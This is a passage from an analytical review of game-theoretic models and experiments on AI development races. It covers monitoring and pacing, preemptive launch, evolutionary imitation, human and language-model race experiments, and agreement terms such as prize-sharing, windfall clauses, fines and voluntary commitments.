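Monitoring therefore has to be fastest when the danger is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Above a hazard of 1.0, a firm would not want to race even if its rival never found out. More patient firms can sustain pacing with slower monitoring. At a hazard of 0.9, reducing r from 3 to 2 extends the longest lag at which they can do so from 0.61 to 0.98. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so fast monitoring makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

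Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest embedding an evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, in the firm to track its research. An evaluator that reported a speed-up immediately would reduce the effective lag to zero.

The model is more useful for showing which changes help than for setting a deadline for inspectors, because its 0.61 cannot be read as a number of months. If r = 3 represented a discount rate of 30 per cent a year, one unit of time would be ten years and 0.61 would be about six years, but profits in a full-speed race would then grow by only about 10 per cent a year. The model also requires discounting to outpace profit growth (r > α − β) so that payoffs stay finite. If profits doubled every year, firms would therefore have to discount the future at more than 69 per cent a year.

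### Launching first at a loss

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives each firm time to respond to its rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* examines the end of a race, when two states are deciding whether to launch a system and whoever launches first gets most of the prize. Launching costs I, and the system stays under control with probability π. If it does, it is worth V, of which the leader gets a share 1 − S and the follower gets S. If it does not, each state loses D. The payoffs are:

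- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead when the first payoff is larger. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both and cancels out, leaving

V > I/((1 − 2S)π).

A state that considers only whether launching has a positive expected value needs a larger prize:

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π).

The paper's "suicide region", in which a state launches at an expected loss, lies between these thresholds. The region exists if D is greater than SI/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). If the follower gets nothing (S = 0), it exists for any positive D.

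With S = 0, I = 1, π = 0.8 and D = 20, a state launches to avoid coming second once V passes 1.25, although launching has a positive value only above 6.25. If V is 4, launching is worth −1.8 and coming second is worth −4. Raising D to 200 reduces these payoffs to −37.8 and −40, but launching is still better by 2.2. A worse disaster raises the 6.25 threshold but doesn't change the 1.25 threshold, so it widens the range of V in which a state launches at a loss to avoid coming second.

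In the model, π rises with time spent on safety research, so fear of a rival also affects how long a state waits. If V stays at 4 and D at 20, a state prefers launching to coming second as soon as π passes 0.25, at which point disaster is still three times as likely as success. On expected value alone, it would wait until π reached 0.875.

A state may be even more eager to launch first if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of staying under control and its rival's has 78 per cent, so that launching first seems to reduce the danger. With D = 20, this lowers the launch threshold from 1.25 to 0.75. With D = 50, the threshold is zero, so the state would launch even if there were no prize. A greater fear of disaster can therefore speed up a race when each state thinks it is more careful than the other.

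The paper uses the cancellation to argue that the size of a disaster cannot deter a race. This conclusion depends on treating the rival's launch as given, as the paper says when it compares its model with the RAND report by Abraham and colleagues, in which countries choose whether to accelerate. In the preemption model, a state that waits always ends up as the follower, and neither state can benefit from both waiting.

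Suppose instead that the rival launches with probability q if the state waits, and that both get 0 if nobody launches. With V = 4 and D = 20, waiting is worth −4q, which is better than −1.8 if q is below 45 per cent. With D = 200, waiting is better if q is below 94.5 per cent. The size of the disaster therefore matters again if the rival might hold back. The rival might also hold back in the paper's own comparison with nuclear weapons, where waiting preserves the status quo and a larger D raises the threshold for a first strike.

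The two models also differ on the effect of "warning shots", limited accidents that make developers more worried. In the preemption model, a warning shot changes little unless it leads to new rules, and it may make a state that trusts its own safety work launch sooner. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a warning shot that raised both firms' estimate of the hazard from 0.4 to 0.9 would make pacing possible. The preemption model is more plausible when a rival is certain to launch within days and nothing can persuade it to stop. It applies poorly to earlier stages, when each side can still see and respond to what the other does.

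### More firms, slower safety research and hidden decisions

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model has only two firms. The simplest way to add a third is to assume that each rival reduces a firm's profits in the same way. The lower cutoff then becomes (1 − g)(α − 2β), and the upper cutoff stays the same. With α = 2, β = 0.5 and g = 0.5, adding a third firm reduces the lower cutoff from 0.75 to 0.50, so pacing becomes possible at lower hazards. The cutoff falls because general progress is worth less to a firm with more competitors. But all three firms have to monitor one another, and a single firm that refuses to slow down sets the frontier for everyone.

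The model also assumes that safety improves at the same rate, g, whatever the firms do. If researchers need access to more capable models to make progress, a slowdown could reduce g. At a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth more than racing only if g stays above 0.1 during the slowdown. If firms paid for the safety research themselves, each could leave the work to its rival, because both benefit from the same threshold. Funding the research through an outside body would avoid this problem.

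Fudenberg and Koh use a different model in *Racing to Ruin* to study firms that cannot see each other clearly. Each of two firms advances at full speed until it stops for good. The danger comes from developing the technology and ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the level of technology at which a firm left developing alone would choose to stop. At that level, either firm can stop first and be sure that its rival will follow. The argument also works for more than two firms.

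With slower detection, a firm that stops first may fall far behind before its rival notices. In one of the paper's examples, the hazard is 1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and r is 0.1. If news of a stop takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, racing forever is an equilibrium. If the average delay is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, though each may hold off, hoping the other will stop first.

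Fudenberg and Koh then allow for the possibility that a rival will never stop, whatever it sees. With the same numbers and an average delay of 2 units, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is willing to stop:

- Below about 9 per cent, both firms race forever in every equilibrium.
- Between about 9 and 17 per cent, willing firms may stop together at once or race forever.
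- Above about 17 per cent, racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50 per cent, two willing firms have at most a 4.4 per cent chance of doing so.

Firms need so little trust here because a safe stop is worth 10 times current profit, while racing forever is worth only about 1.2 times current profit. If the difference were smaller, they would need more trust.

These results also depend on the danger ending when development stops. If existing systems remain dangerous, stopping does not remove that danger, so a firm's decision to stop depends on how fast the hazard is growing. A hazard that is higher but not growing can then prolong the race, because firms that may soon lose everything have less to protect. The pacing model avoids this problem because safety research eventually catches up with existing systems.

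In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the firms agree on the hazard. If they didn't, one unworried firm could rule out an agreement to go slow, as in the abstention game. In the pacing example, a firm that put the hazard at 0.4 would expect 0.417 from racing and 0.400 from pacing, so both firms would race.

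## Evolutionary models and experiments with human and AI players

In evolutionary game theory, developers copy strategies that earn more, whereas in the models so far they work out the best reply. They don't need to calculate perfectly, but the approach assumes that they race often enough, or see enough other races, to learn from the results.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, used this approach to find out when safe development would spread. In their main examples, 100 teams race each other in pairs. A team with an average payoff of f compares itself with another team, picked at random, whose payoff is f′. It copies that team's strategy with probability

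1/(1 + e^(−β(f′ − f))),

where β measures how strongly teams respond to differences in payoff. With β = 0.1, a team copies a rival that earns 10 more 73 per cent of the time, and one that earns the same half the time. Occasionally a team tries a strategy at random, which gives new strategies a chance to take hold.

### A race with a prize and a market

A race consists of W development steps. A safe team completes one step per round, and an unsafe team completes s steps. Both also sell products along the way. In each round they share a market worth b in proportion to their speeds, and a safe team pays a safety cost c. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, a team earns the following in one round:

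| Team's own payoff | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Team is safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Team is unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The first team to finish wins a prize B, and teams that tie share it. A team that is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The setback harms only that team. In some versions, inspectors may also expose an unsafe team, which then sells nothing that round.

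Teams can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe team starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move.

Han and colleagues score each strategy by its average payoff per round. With B = 10,000, a 60 per cent risk and no inspectors, the length of the race changes the game:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, 100 steps | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe, 100 steps | 61 | 30.8 |
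| Safe, 1,000,000 steps | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe, 1,000,000 steps | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The short race is a prisoner's dilemma because the prize is worth far more than the market, and an unsafe team is sure to beat a safe one. In the long race, the prize adds almost nothing to a round's payoff, which makes it an assurance game.

### When safety spreads in a short race

If we ignore the market and measure payoffs in units of B/W, two safe teams get R = 1/2 each, and a safe team that meets an unsafe one gets S = 0. The unsafe team gets T = (1 − p)s, and two unsafe teams get P = (1 − p)s/2 each. Teams are better off if everyone is safe when R is greater than P, which requires

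p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safety spreads is a separate question. Imitation tends to favour the risk-dominant strategy, the one that earns more against a rival equally likely to choose either. Safety is risk-dominant if R + S is greater than T + P, which requires

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

For s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent:

| Risk of a setback | What spreads | What is better for the teams | Type of game |
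|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Deadlock |
| 33% to 67% | Unsafe | Safe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 67% to 78% | Unsafe | Safe | Assurance game |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Assurance game |

Between 67 and 78 per cent, an agreement to be safe would be self-enforcing, but imitation still favours unsafe development because a team with no assurance about its rival loses too much by being safe alone. The running example with f = 1.5 has a similar range, from d = 16.7 per cent, where mutual payment becomes stable, to about 18.2 per cent, where paying becomes risk-dominant.

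Conditional safety doesn't help in a short race, because a conditionally safe team is already half a step behind by the time it responds to an unsafe rival and never catches up.

Safety spreads less easily when more teams compete. With N teams, the second threshold becomes 1 − 1/(sN(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)), which is 88 per cent for three teams and 94 per cent for five. The first threshold stays at 33 per cent. Neither threshold changes if setbacks also harm safe rivals, because a safe team that loses a short race has almost nothing left to lose.

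Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm when the risk is below 33 per cent, because unsafe development then makes the teams better off. This conclusion depends on measuring payoffs per round. Two unsafe teams share the same prize as two safe ones but win it in two-thirds of the time, so they earn 50 per cent more per round. If teams cared only about the total prize from a single race, mutual safety would be better at any positive risk. The comparison also leaves out harm to anyone outside the race.

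### Long races and the case for more risk

In a long race without inspectors, the teams earn more collectively by being safe once the risk exceeds 50 per cent. Always-safe teams displace always-unsafe ones only when the risk is above 64 per cent, but conditionally safe teams can displace them from 25 per cent. Between 25 and 50 per cent, safety therefore spreads even though the teams would earn more without it. Han and colleagues argue that governments should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

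This result depends on an assumption in the paper's payoff table that a conditionally safe team runs no risk of a setback once it has switched to unsafe development, even though it is then unsafe in almost every round. If it ran the same risk as its rival, it would displace unsafe teams only when that risk was above 50 per cent, the same level above which safety is better for both teams.

Inspections can produce too much caution even without this quirk. If inspectors expose an unsafe team half the time, always-safe teams displace unsafe ones at any level of risk, partly because a safe team takes the whole market when its rival is exposed. But below a risk of 33 per cent, the teams would earn more if all were unsafe. The same inspections have little effect in a short race, because an exposed team loses one round's sales and can still win the prize. Later versions of the model add stronger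 sanctions, rewards and voluntary pledges.

### Unequal networks of developers

Real companies compete with some rivals and not others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models this by placing always-safe and always-unsafe teams on networks, where each team races and copies only its neighbours. A grid in which every team has four neighbours gave nearly the same results as a population in which every team races every other. Scale-free networks, in which a few teams have very many links and most have few, made unsafe development much less common in short races.

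An invented example suggests why. In a short race with s = 1.5 and a 50 per cent risk, a hub with 50 rivals earns 25 (in units of B/W) if it is safe and they copy it, but only 18.75 if it is unsafe and they copy it. A small unsafe team with two safe rivals earns 1.5, so it is much more likely to copy a safe hub than the hub is to copy it.

The example depends on adding up a team's payoffs from all its races, because per race the small unsafe team earns 0.75 and the safe hub earns 0.5. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's payoff by its number of neighbours, the benefit of unequal networks almost disappeared.

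They also made some of the best-connected teams always develop safely. In short races, a small number of these teams greatly reduced unsafe development among the others. In long races, doing this to only the best-connected team out of 1,000 was usually enough to make every team develop safely, even when the risk was so low that the teams would have earned more by being unsafe.

This gives regulators a reason to start with the companies that others imitate. It is less relevant to a race between a few leading developers, who all compete with one another and so resemble the fully connected population.

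### A race between people

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested the model on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other participant.

The payoffs per round were 1.0, 0.6, 2.4 and 2.0, as in the original model. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

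Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player chose the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a player who chose the unsafe option in a third of the rounds under a 60 per cent maximum faced a 20 per cent risk.

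For players who never change course, we can calculate the expected payoffs over nine rounds, with p as the maximum risk:

- Two safe players get R = 50 + 9 × 1.0 = 59 each.
- A safe player who faces an unsafe one gets S = 9 × 0.6 = 5.4.
- The unsafe player in that race gets T = (1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p).
- Two unsafe players get P = (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2.0) = 68(1 − p) each.

Comparing R with P, then R with T, then S with P gives three thresholds:

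| Maximum risk | Game | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13.2% | Deadlock | Both unsafe |
| 13.2% to 51.5% | Prisoner's dilemma | Both unsafe |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | Assurance game | Both safe, or both unsafe |
| Above 92.1% | Harmony | Both safe |

None of the three groups was therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. The 10 per cent group was in a deadlock, and the other two were in assurance games that required very different amounts of trust:

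| Maximum risk | Confidence needed that the rival will be safe | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Safety is never best | 64.0% |
| 60% | 68% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 3% | 56.4% |

### How people responded

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would act more safely at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but found no difference. They added the 10 per cent group later. Its members acted unsafely somewhat more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once regressions controlled for nationality and other characteristics. The groups also took part at different times, and 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group.

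Always being safe is not an equilibrium in any of the groups once players can mix their choices, because a single unsafe choice can be very profitable. In the 90 per cent group, a player who is unsafe once in nine rounds against a rival who is always safe finishes half a step ahead, with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. That player expects 0.9 × 110.4, or 99 points, instead of the 59 points (£1.18) expected from always being safe. People in this group would look reckless if we assumed that players never changed course, since two players who are always unsafe expect about 14 pence each, while two who are always safe expect £1.18.

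Fernández Domingos and Han compared players who were always safe, always unsafe, conditionally safe, or conditionally safe after an unsafe first move. At a 90 per cent maximum risk, the only equilibrium is for both players to be conditionally safe, partly because the loser can end up with more points than the winner can expect. Over nine rounds against an always-unsafe rival, a conditionally safe player finishes just behind and keeps 16.6 points, while the winner's expected score is 11.8 after accounting for the risk of a setback.

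With strong imitation, the evolutionary version of this game predicts that players will act unsafely 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time in the three groups. People's choices varied far less between groups. The model fits them best when the strength of imitation, β, is 0.01. At that value, a player copies someone who earns 50 more points only 62 per cent of the time. Because the fit needs this much randomness, it is weak evidence that imitation explains what people did.

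A rival's last move predicted people's choices better than the level of risk did. For a player who had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. Some of this may be because some pairs were riskier than others throughout. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows for such differences, the ratio was about 1.3, just short of statistical significance.

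The evidence on falling behind is more mixed than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, as we would expect from the tax game, where a player who is behind has more reason to skip safety costs. But after a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

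People's general willingness to take risks did not predict whether they developed unsafely in the race. Participants showed this willingness before the race by choosing one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed payment to a coin flip between 2 and 70 points.

### A race between language models

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*, a follow-up to the experiment, put language models in the same two-player race. The researchers tested seven models and compared their first five rounds with those of the human participants. GPT-5-nano was the safest, making unsafe choices 17 per cent of the time, followed by Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human figure of 56 per cent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

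The models also responded differently to risk. For five of them, the paper gives the share of unsafe choices at each maximum risk:

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

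Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe option in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. This is close to the best choice for players who never change course, because the game at the lowest risk is a deadlock, where being unsafe is best whatever the rival does, while at the highest risk being safe is best for anyone even slightly confident that the rival will be safe too.

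People varied much more than any one model. Grouping similar sequences of moves produced eleven common patterns, all of which occurred among people. Two patterns covered every race by Claude Opus 5, and three covered 95 per cent of those by GPT-5-nano. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none of the eleven, so it did not play like people even though its average was similar to theirs. A simulation that replaced people with copies of one model could therefore match the human average but miss the unusual players who start or stop a race.

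The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models:

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% unsafe | 26.8% unsafe | 21.9% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% unsafe | 87.0% unsafe | 84.0% unsafe |

These results do not isolate the effect of extra rivals, because the market stays the same size while each safe player still pays the full safety cost. If everyone is safe, each earns 0.33 per round with three players, 0 with four and −0.2 with five. Each combination of model, risk and number of players also had only ten races.

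In these larger races, GPT-5-nano was unsafe in 20 per cent of decisions when leading or tied for the lead, and in 33 per cent when last. The pattern reversed when the instructions described the company's executive as a risk-taker, probably because players who had already been unsafe more often had moved into the lead. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same in every position.

The description of the executive had a much larger effect than position. Across the models tested this way, switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A model's behaviour in this game therefore depends heavily on its instructions and does not reveal a stable attitude to risk.

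It is also unclear how well these models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It was right 97 per cent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 per cent when updating the state of the race and 17 per cent when calculating expected payoffs. Telling it the immediate consequences of each move raised its share of unsafe choices from 52 to 61 per cent, although the game had not changed.

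### Small prizes and private setbacks

A participant who suffered a setback lost a couple of pounds, and the language models had no money of their own at stake. These races can show how players respond to rules and to each other, but not how often a company or government would risk catastrophe.

A setback also affected only the player who suffered it, and a player who finished behind was completely protected, which is why deliberately losing could increase a player's earnings. If a winner's setback wiped out both players' earnings, losing would no longer offer this protection. For two players who never change course, the first threshold would fall from 13.2 to about 6.9 per cent, because two unsafe players who tied would each face both their own risk and the other's. The thresholds at 51.5 and 92.1 per cent would stay the same. Sharing setbacks would therefore make mutual safety more valuable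 but no easier to sustain.

Neither experiment tested an agreement, because players could not talk, sign contracts or pay each other to be safe. They could see their rivals' moves and progress after every round, which is more than real developers can usually see. Human players still chose unsafe development more than half the time, including in the two groups where mutual safety would have been stable between players who stuck to one choice throughout.

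## Terms that make an agreement hold

Unlike the players in these experiments, real developers could agree to share the prize or to pay fines for cheating. Some terms remove the temptation to cheat by lowering T to R or below. Others don't change the payoffs but give each side more reason to trust the other, which helps only if the game is already an assurance game.

### Splitting the prize

Mutual payment is easier to sustain when enmity is low, because losing to a safe rival is then worth 1 − e instead of 0. Two developers that pay the safety cost get R = 1 − e/2 each. A developer that skips alone gets

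T = (f(1 − d) + 1 − e)/(f + 1).

R is at least as large as T when

d ≥ e(f − 1)/(2f).

With f = 1.5, lowering e from 1 to 0.5 reduces the threshold from 16.7 to 8.3 per cent. It also reduces the highest d at which mutual skipping is stable, e(f − 1)/(2 + e(f − 1)), from 20 to 11.1 per cent.

A contract can have the same effect as developers liking each other more. Suppose the winner must give the loser a share x of the prize. Losing to a safe rival is then worth x/(1 − x) times as much as winning, so effective enmity falls from 1 to (1 − 2x)/(1 − x). Giving away a third of the prize halves the enmity. At d = 0.05, where the original game was a prisoner's dilemma, the winner has to give away about 41 per cent of the prize to make it stable for both developers to pay the safety costs.

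Sharing the prize also works in the launch race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Without sharing, a state facing a disaster loss of 20 launches at an expected loss if the prize is between 1.25 and 6.25. If the follower receives 44 per cent of the prize, both limits rise to 11.25, so a state no longer launches at an expected loss. A worse disaster requires a more equal split, approaching half each.

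### The windfall clause

Bova and colleagues study a version in which the winner gives to good causes instead of to its rivals. Every firm pledges a share τ of any enormous profits from AI. How bad a donation is for a firm depends on what it thinks of the causes, which the model measures by donation enmity, h. If h is 0.4, a firm regards a prize that goes entirely to the causes as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

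The rest of the model is the 2013 race, in which the winner's safety level s is the chance of avoiding disaster. With the clause, the payoffs are:

- Winner: (1 − τh)s
- Loser: (1 − τh − (1 − τ)e)s

Both contain the factor 1 − τh, which makes the whole race less valuable but doesn't affect anyone's choice of safety. What matters for safety is the gap between winning and losing, and the clause narrows it as if enmity had fallen to

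e(1 − τ)/(1 − τh).

If firms pledge everything, effective enmity is zero and they all choose full safety. A smaller pledge has a partial effect. The table shows two firms with e = 0.5 and µ = 2 that sign before they know their capabilities and then race with public information:

| Share pledged | Risk of disaster if h = 0.3 | Each firm's payoff if h = 0.3 | Each firm's payoff if h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
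| None | 22.9% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Half | 14.0% | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| All | 0% | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A full pledge is worth 1 − h to each firm, so firms gain from it if h is below 1 minus the payoff they expect without a clause. That limit is about 0.42 here. With five firms it rises to 0.67, because the race without a clause is so dangerous that each firm expects only 0.33 from it. Firms would then sign even if they would rather see a rival keep the prize than give their own winnings to the causes. (Bova and colleagues advise policymakers not to make a race more dangerous in order to get signatures.)

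The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm risks giving up its profits while a rival keeps its own. Signing is therefore safe for any firm that would rather have everyone sign than no one.

Firms can also sign after they learn their capabilities. In the 2013 model, a bare promise of full safety failed between two teams with capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9 and an enmity of 0.5, because the weaker team gained by breaking it. If h is 0.4 and both teams pledge 53 per cent, the leader chooses full safety and its payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.79. The weaker team's payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.55, which is at least as much as it would get by overtaking the leader.

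A firm that signs early can still have an incentive to leave later, although Bova and colleagues conclude otherwise. A leader already far enough ahead to choose full safety gets a payoff of 1 without the clause and 1 − h under a full pledge. In the two-firm example, the leader would prefer no clause in about 72 per cent of races when h = 0.4, and in 60 per cent even when h = 0.1. An early clause therefore has to bind a firm that later wants to leave.

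Courts could enforce the clause knowing only which firm won and how much it earned. Nobody would have to inspect safety work, which is a considerable advantage over most other terms. The clause is weak because the court must collect from a firm that has just become extremely powerful. Bova and colleagues note that such a winner might be able to disrupt the legal proceedings.

### How large a fine has to be

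A fine directly reduces the gain from cheating. In the running example with d = 0.05, a developer gains 0.07, or 7 per cent of the prize, by skipping the safety cost while its rival pays it. A fine of that size removes the temptation if every cheat is caught. If inspectors catch only half of all cheats, the fine has to be 14 per cent.

At 7 per cent, though, each developer still prefers to skip if it expects its rival to skip, because skipping then gains it 0.075. If the fine is certain to be imposed, one between 7 and 7.5 per cent turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and a larger one makes paying for safety the best choice whatever the rival does.

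These figures assume that the cheat pays the fine however the race ends. If the authority can collect only from a cheat that wins without a disaster, which happens 57 per cent of the time, the fine has to be 12.3 per cent with certain detection and about 25 per cent if inspectors catch half of all cheats. False accusations also raise the required fine, even if it can always be collected. If inspectors catch half of all cheats but also accuse one honest developer in ten, cheating raises the chance of a fine by only 40 percentage points, and the fine has to be 17.5 per cent.

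The fine can be smaller if cheating brings less of an advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares possible agreements between states by how much defecting first would raise a state's chance of winning the race under each one. The smaller the increase, the more stable the agreement. If a quick response held the defector's chance of winning to 55 per cent instead of 60, a fine of 2.25 per cent would be enough.

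Liability is a fine due only after a disaster. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the liability needed is twice the loss each state suffers, or 40 in the example above. A state that would owe this much on top of its own loss prefers launching to coming second only if the prize exceeds 11.25, the value below which launching makes the two states worse off in total.

A government can fine companies under its jurisdiction, but no court can reliably fine a superpower, so the threat of renewed racing has to deter breaches between states. Fudenberg and Koh showed how much the effectiveness of that threat depends on how soon each side notices a breach.

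A payment for compliance changes a developer's incentive as much as a fine of the same size. Giving 7 per cent of the prize to each developer that pays the safety cost also removes the temptation to skip it. But the sponsor has to pay every developer that complies, while an authority seldom has to collect a fine that deters violations. Jensen and colleagues left one such payment, a conditional subsidy for computing power, to future work.

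### Punishing unsafe rivals and helping safe ones

Competitors can also punish and reward each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds both to the evolutionary race model. A safe team can slow a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. It can also speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action slows the team that takes it.

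In a short race with s = 1.5, unsafe development spread at any risk of a setback below 78 per cent, although the teams were better off being safe above 33 per cent. Suppose punishment slows the punisher and the unsafe team by the same amount. With a race of 100 steps and a very large prize, the model's payoffs imply these thresholds:

| Cut in each team's speed | Imitation favours punishers over unsafe teams above a risk of |
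|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.75 | 67% |
| 1.125 | 56% |
| 1.5 or more | 33% |

So even a punishment that hurts the punisher as much as the offender can help. But with a cut below 1.5, the unsafe team still wins the race. It earns less only because the race takes longer and the model counts payoffs per round. A team that cared about the prize but not about how long it took to win would not be deterred until the cut reached 1.5, when neither team can finish.

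Punishment is much more effective when it slows the punisher only a little. If a punisher gives up 0.3 of its speed to take 1.0 from an unsafe rival, it moves at 0.7 while the rival moves at 0.5, and the safe team wins. This suppresses unsafe development even at risks below 33 per cent, where the teams would earn more by being unsafe. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

Rewards do not cause over-regulation in the model, but they are usually less effective. Imitation favours teams that reward over unsafe ones if

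p > 1 − (1 + b − c)/(3s),

where b is the speed the recipient gains and c is the speed the giver loses. A reward that gives as much as it costs achieves nothing, because the threshold stays at 78 per cent. With b = 3 and c = 1.5, it falls to 44 per cent.

Rewarding teams also remain rare, because safe teams that accept help without giving any always do better. Once those teams have replaced the rewarders, unsafe teams can return. Rewarders mainly help safe development recover.

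Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and sanctions when there is early evidence that the risk is high. Neither needs a central authority, but rivals must be able to see what each other did in the last round. However, a team that can slow down its competitors may be tempted to do so for its own advantage. In the model, only safe teams can punish, and they can punish only unsafe teams.

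### Punishing only those who promised

A regulator could avoid over-regulation by punishing unsafe development only when the risk is above 33 per cent, but it may not know the risk in time. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models an alternative in which each team can offer, before a race, to be safe in every round. The commitment stands only if both teams agree. Only a team that makes the commitment and then breaks it can be sanctioned, so a team that openly refuses can develop unsafely without punishment.

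The important strategy is to be safe with a rival that also commits, unsafe with one that refuses, and to punish one that cheats. We can see why it spreads by measuring payoffs as before, in units of the prize divided by the number of steps. At a 50 per cent risk:

- Two teams that commit and keep their word get 0.5 each.
- If either team refuses, both are unsafe and get 0.375 each.

A team that commits loses nothing if its rival refuses and gains 0.125 if its rival agrees. More generally, ignoring any small cost of making the commitment, a team benefits from committing exactly when R exceeds P, which happens above 33 per cent. Below that level, teams do better by refusing, and nobody punishes them for it. The teams therefore end up with whichever outcome is better for them, even though no regulator has measured the risk.

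Conditional commitment solves the problem of trust but still leaves teams tempted to cheat. At a 50 per cent risk, a team that commits and then cheats would get a payoff of 0.75 if nobody punished it. When Han and colleagues made punishment set back the punisher as much as the offender, some cheats survived. An outside institution can impose the sanction instead, with similar results. Cutting a cheat's speed by 1.0 works better than cutting it by 0.5, which only brings the cheat down to the speed of a safe team.

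This arrangement needs a public record of who has committed and a way to check whether they comply. The White House accord includes a commitment but no sanction for breaking it. In this model, a setback ruins only the team that took the risk, so two teams that refuse to commit endanger only themselves. The freedom to refuse is harder to defend when a disaster would hurt everyone.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

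A leader could also give the laggard something worth more to it than racing. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stops its own research.

Two states each hold a stock of AI knowledge, and the leader's is larger by a gap G. In each period, a state can pay 1 to do research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery at the frontier might be transformative AI, which ends the race. The winner then receives a benefit in every later period and the loser bears a cost. An ordinary discovery is worth α per period to the leader if only the leader has it, and α/2 per period to each state if both have it.

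Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both race from then on. The leader gains because it is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gains because it receives knowledge without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, since only one state is experimenting.

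The pact holds if each state prefers it to a race, which depends on the size of the gap between them. A laggard that is close behind would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. A leader that is far ahead has little to fear from a race, so it would rather keep its discoveries. In one of the draft's examples, the pact holds only at a gap of 2, because the laggard breaks it at 1 and the leader breaks it at 3 or more.

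In that example, α is 0.9, each state has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery per period, and future payoffs lose 5 per cent of their value each period. A discovery that the leader already has is therefore worth about 8.6 to a laggard that makes it independently. A period of research gives the laggard an expected gain of 3.4 and a loss of 1.25, including its own losses from accidents, so it never gives up, however far behind it is. But its threat to the leader shrinks quickly as the gap widens. The chance that the laggard wins transformative AI lowers the leader's payoff by about 13 if a race starts at a gap of 1, 7.5 at a gap of 2 and 4.2 at a gap of 3.

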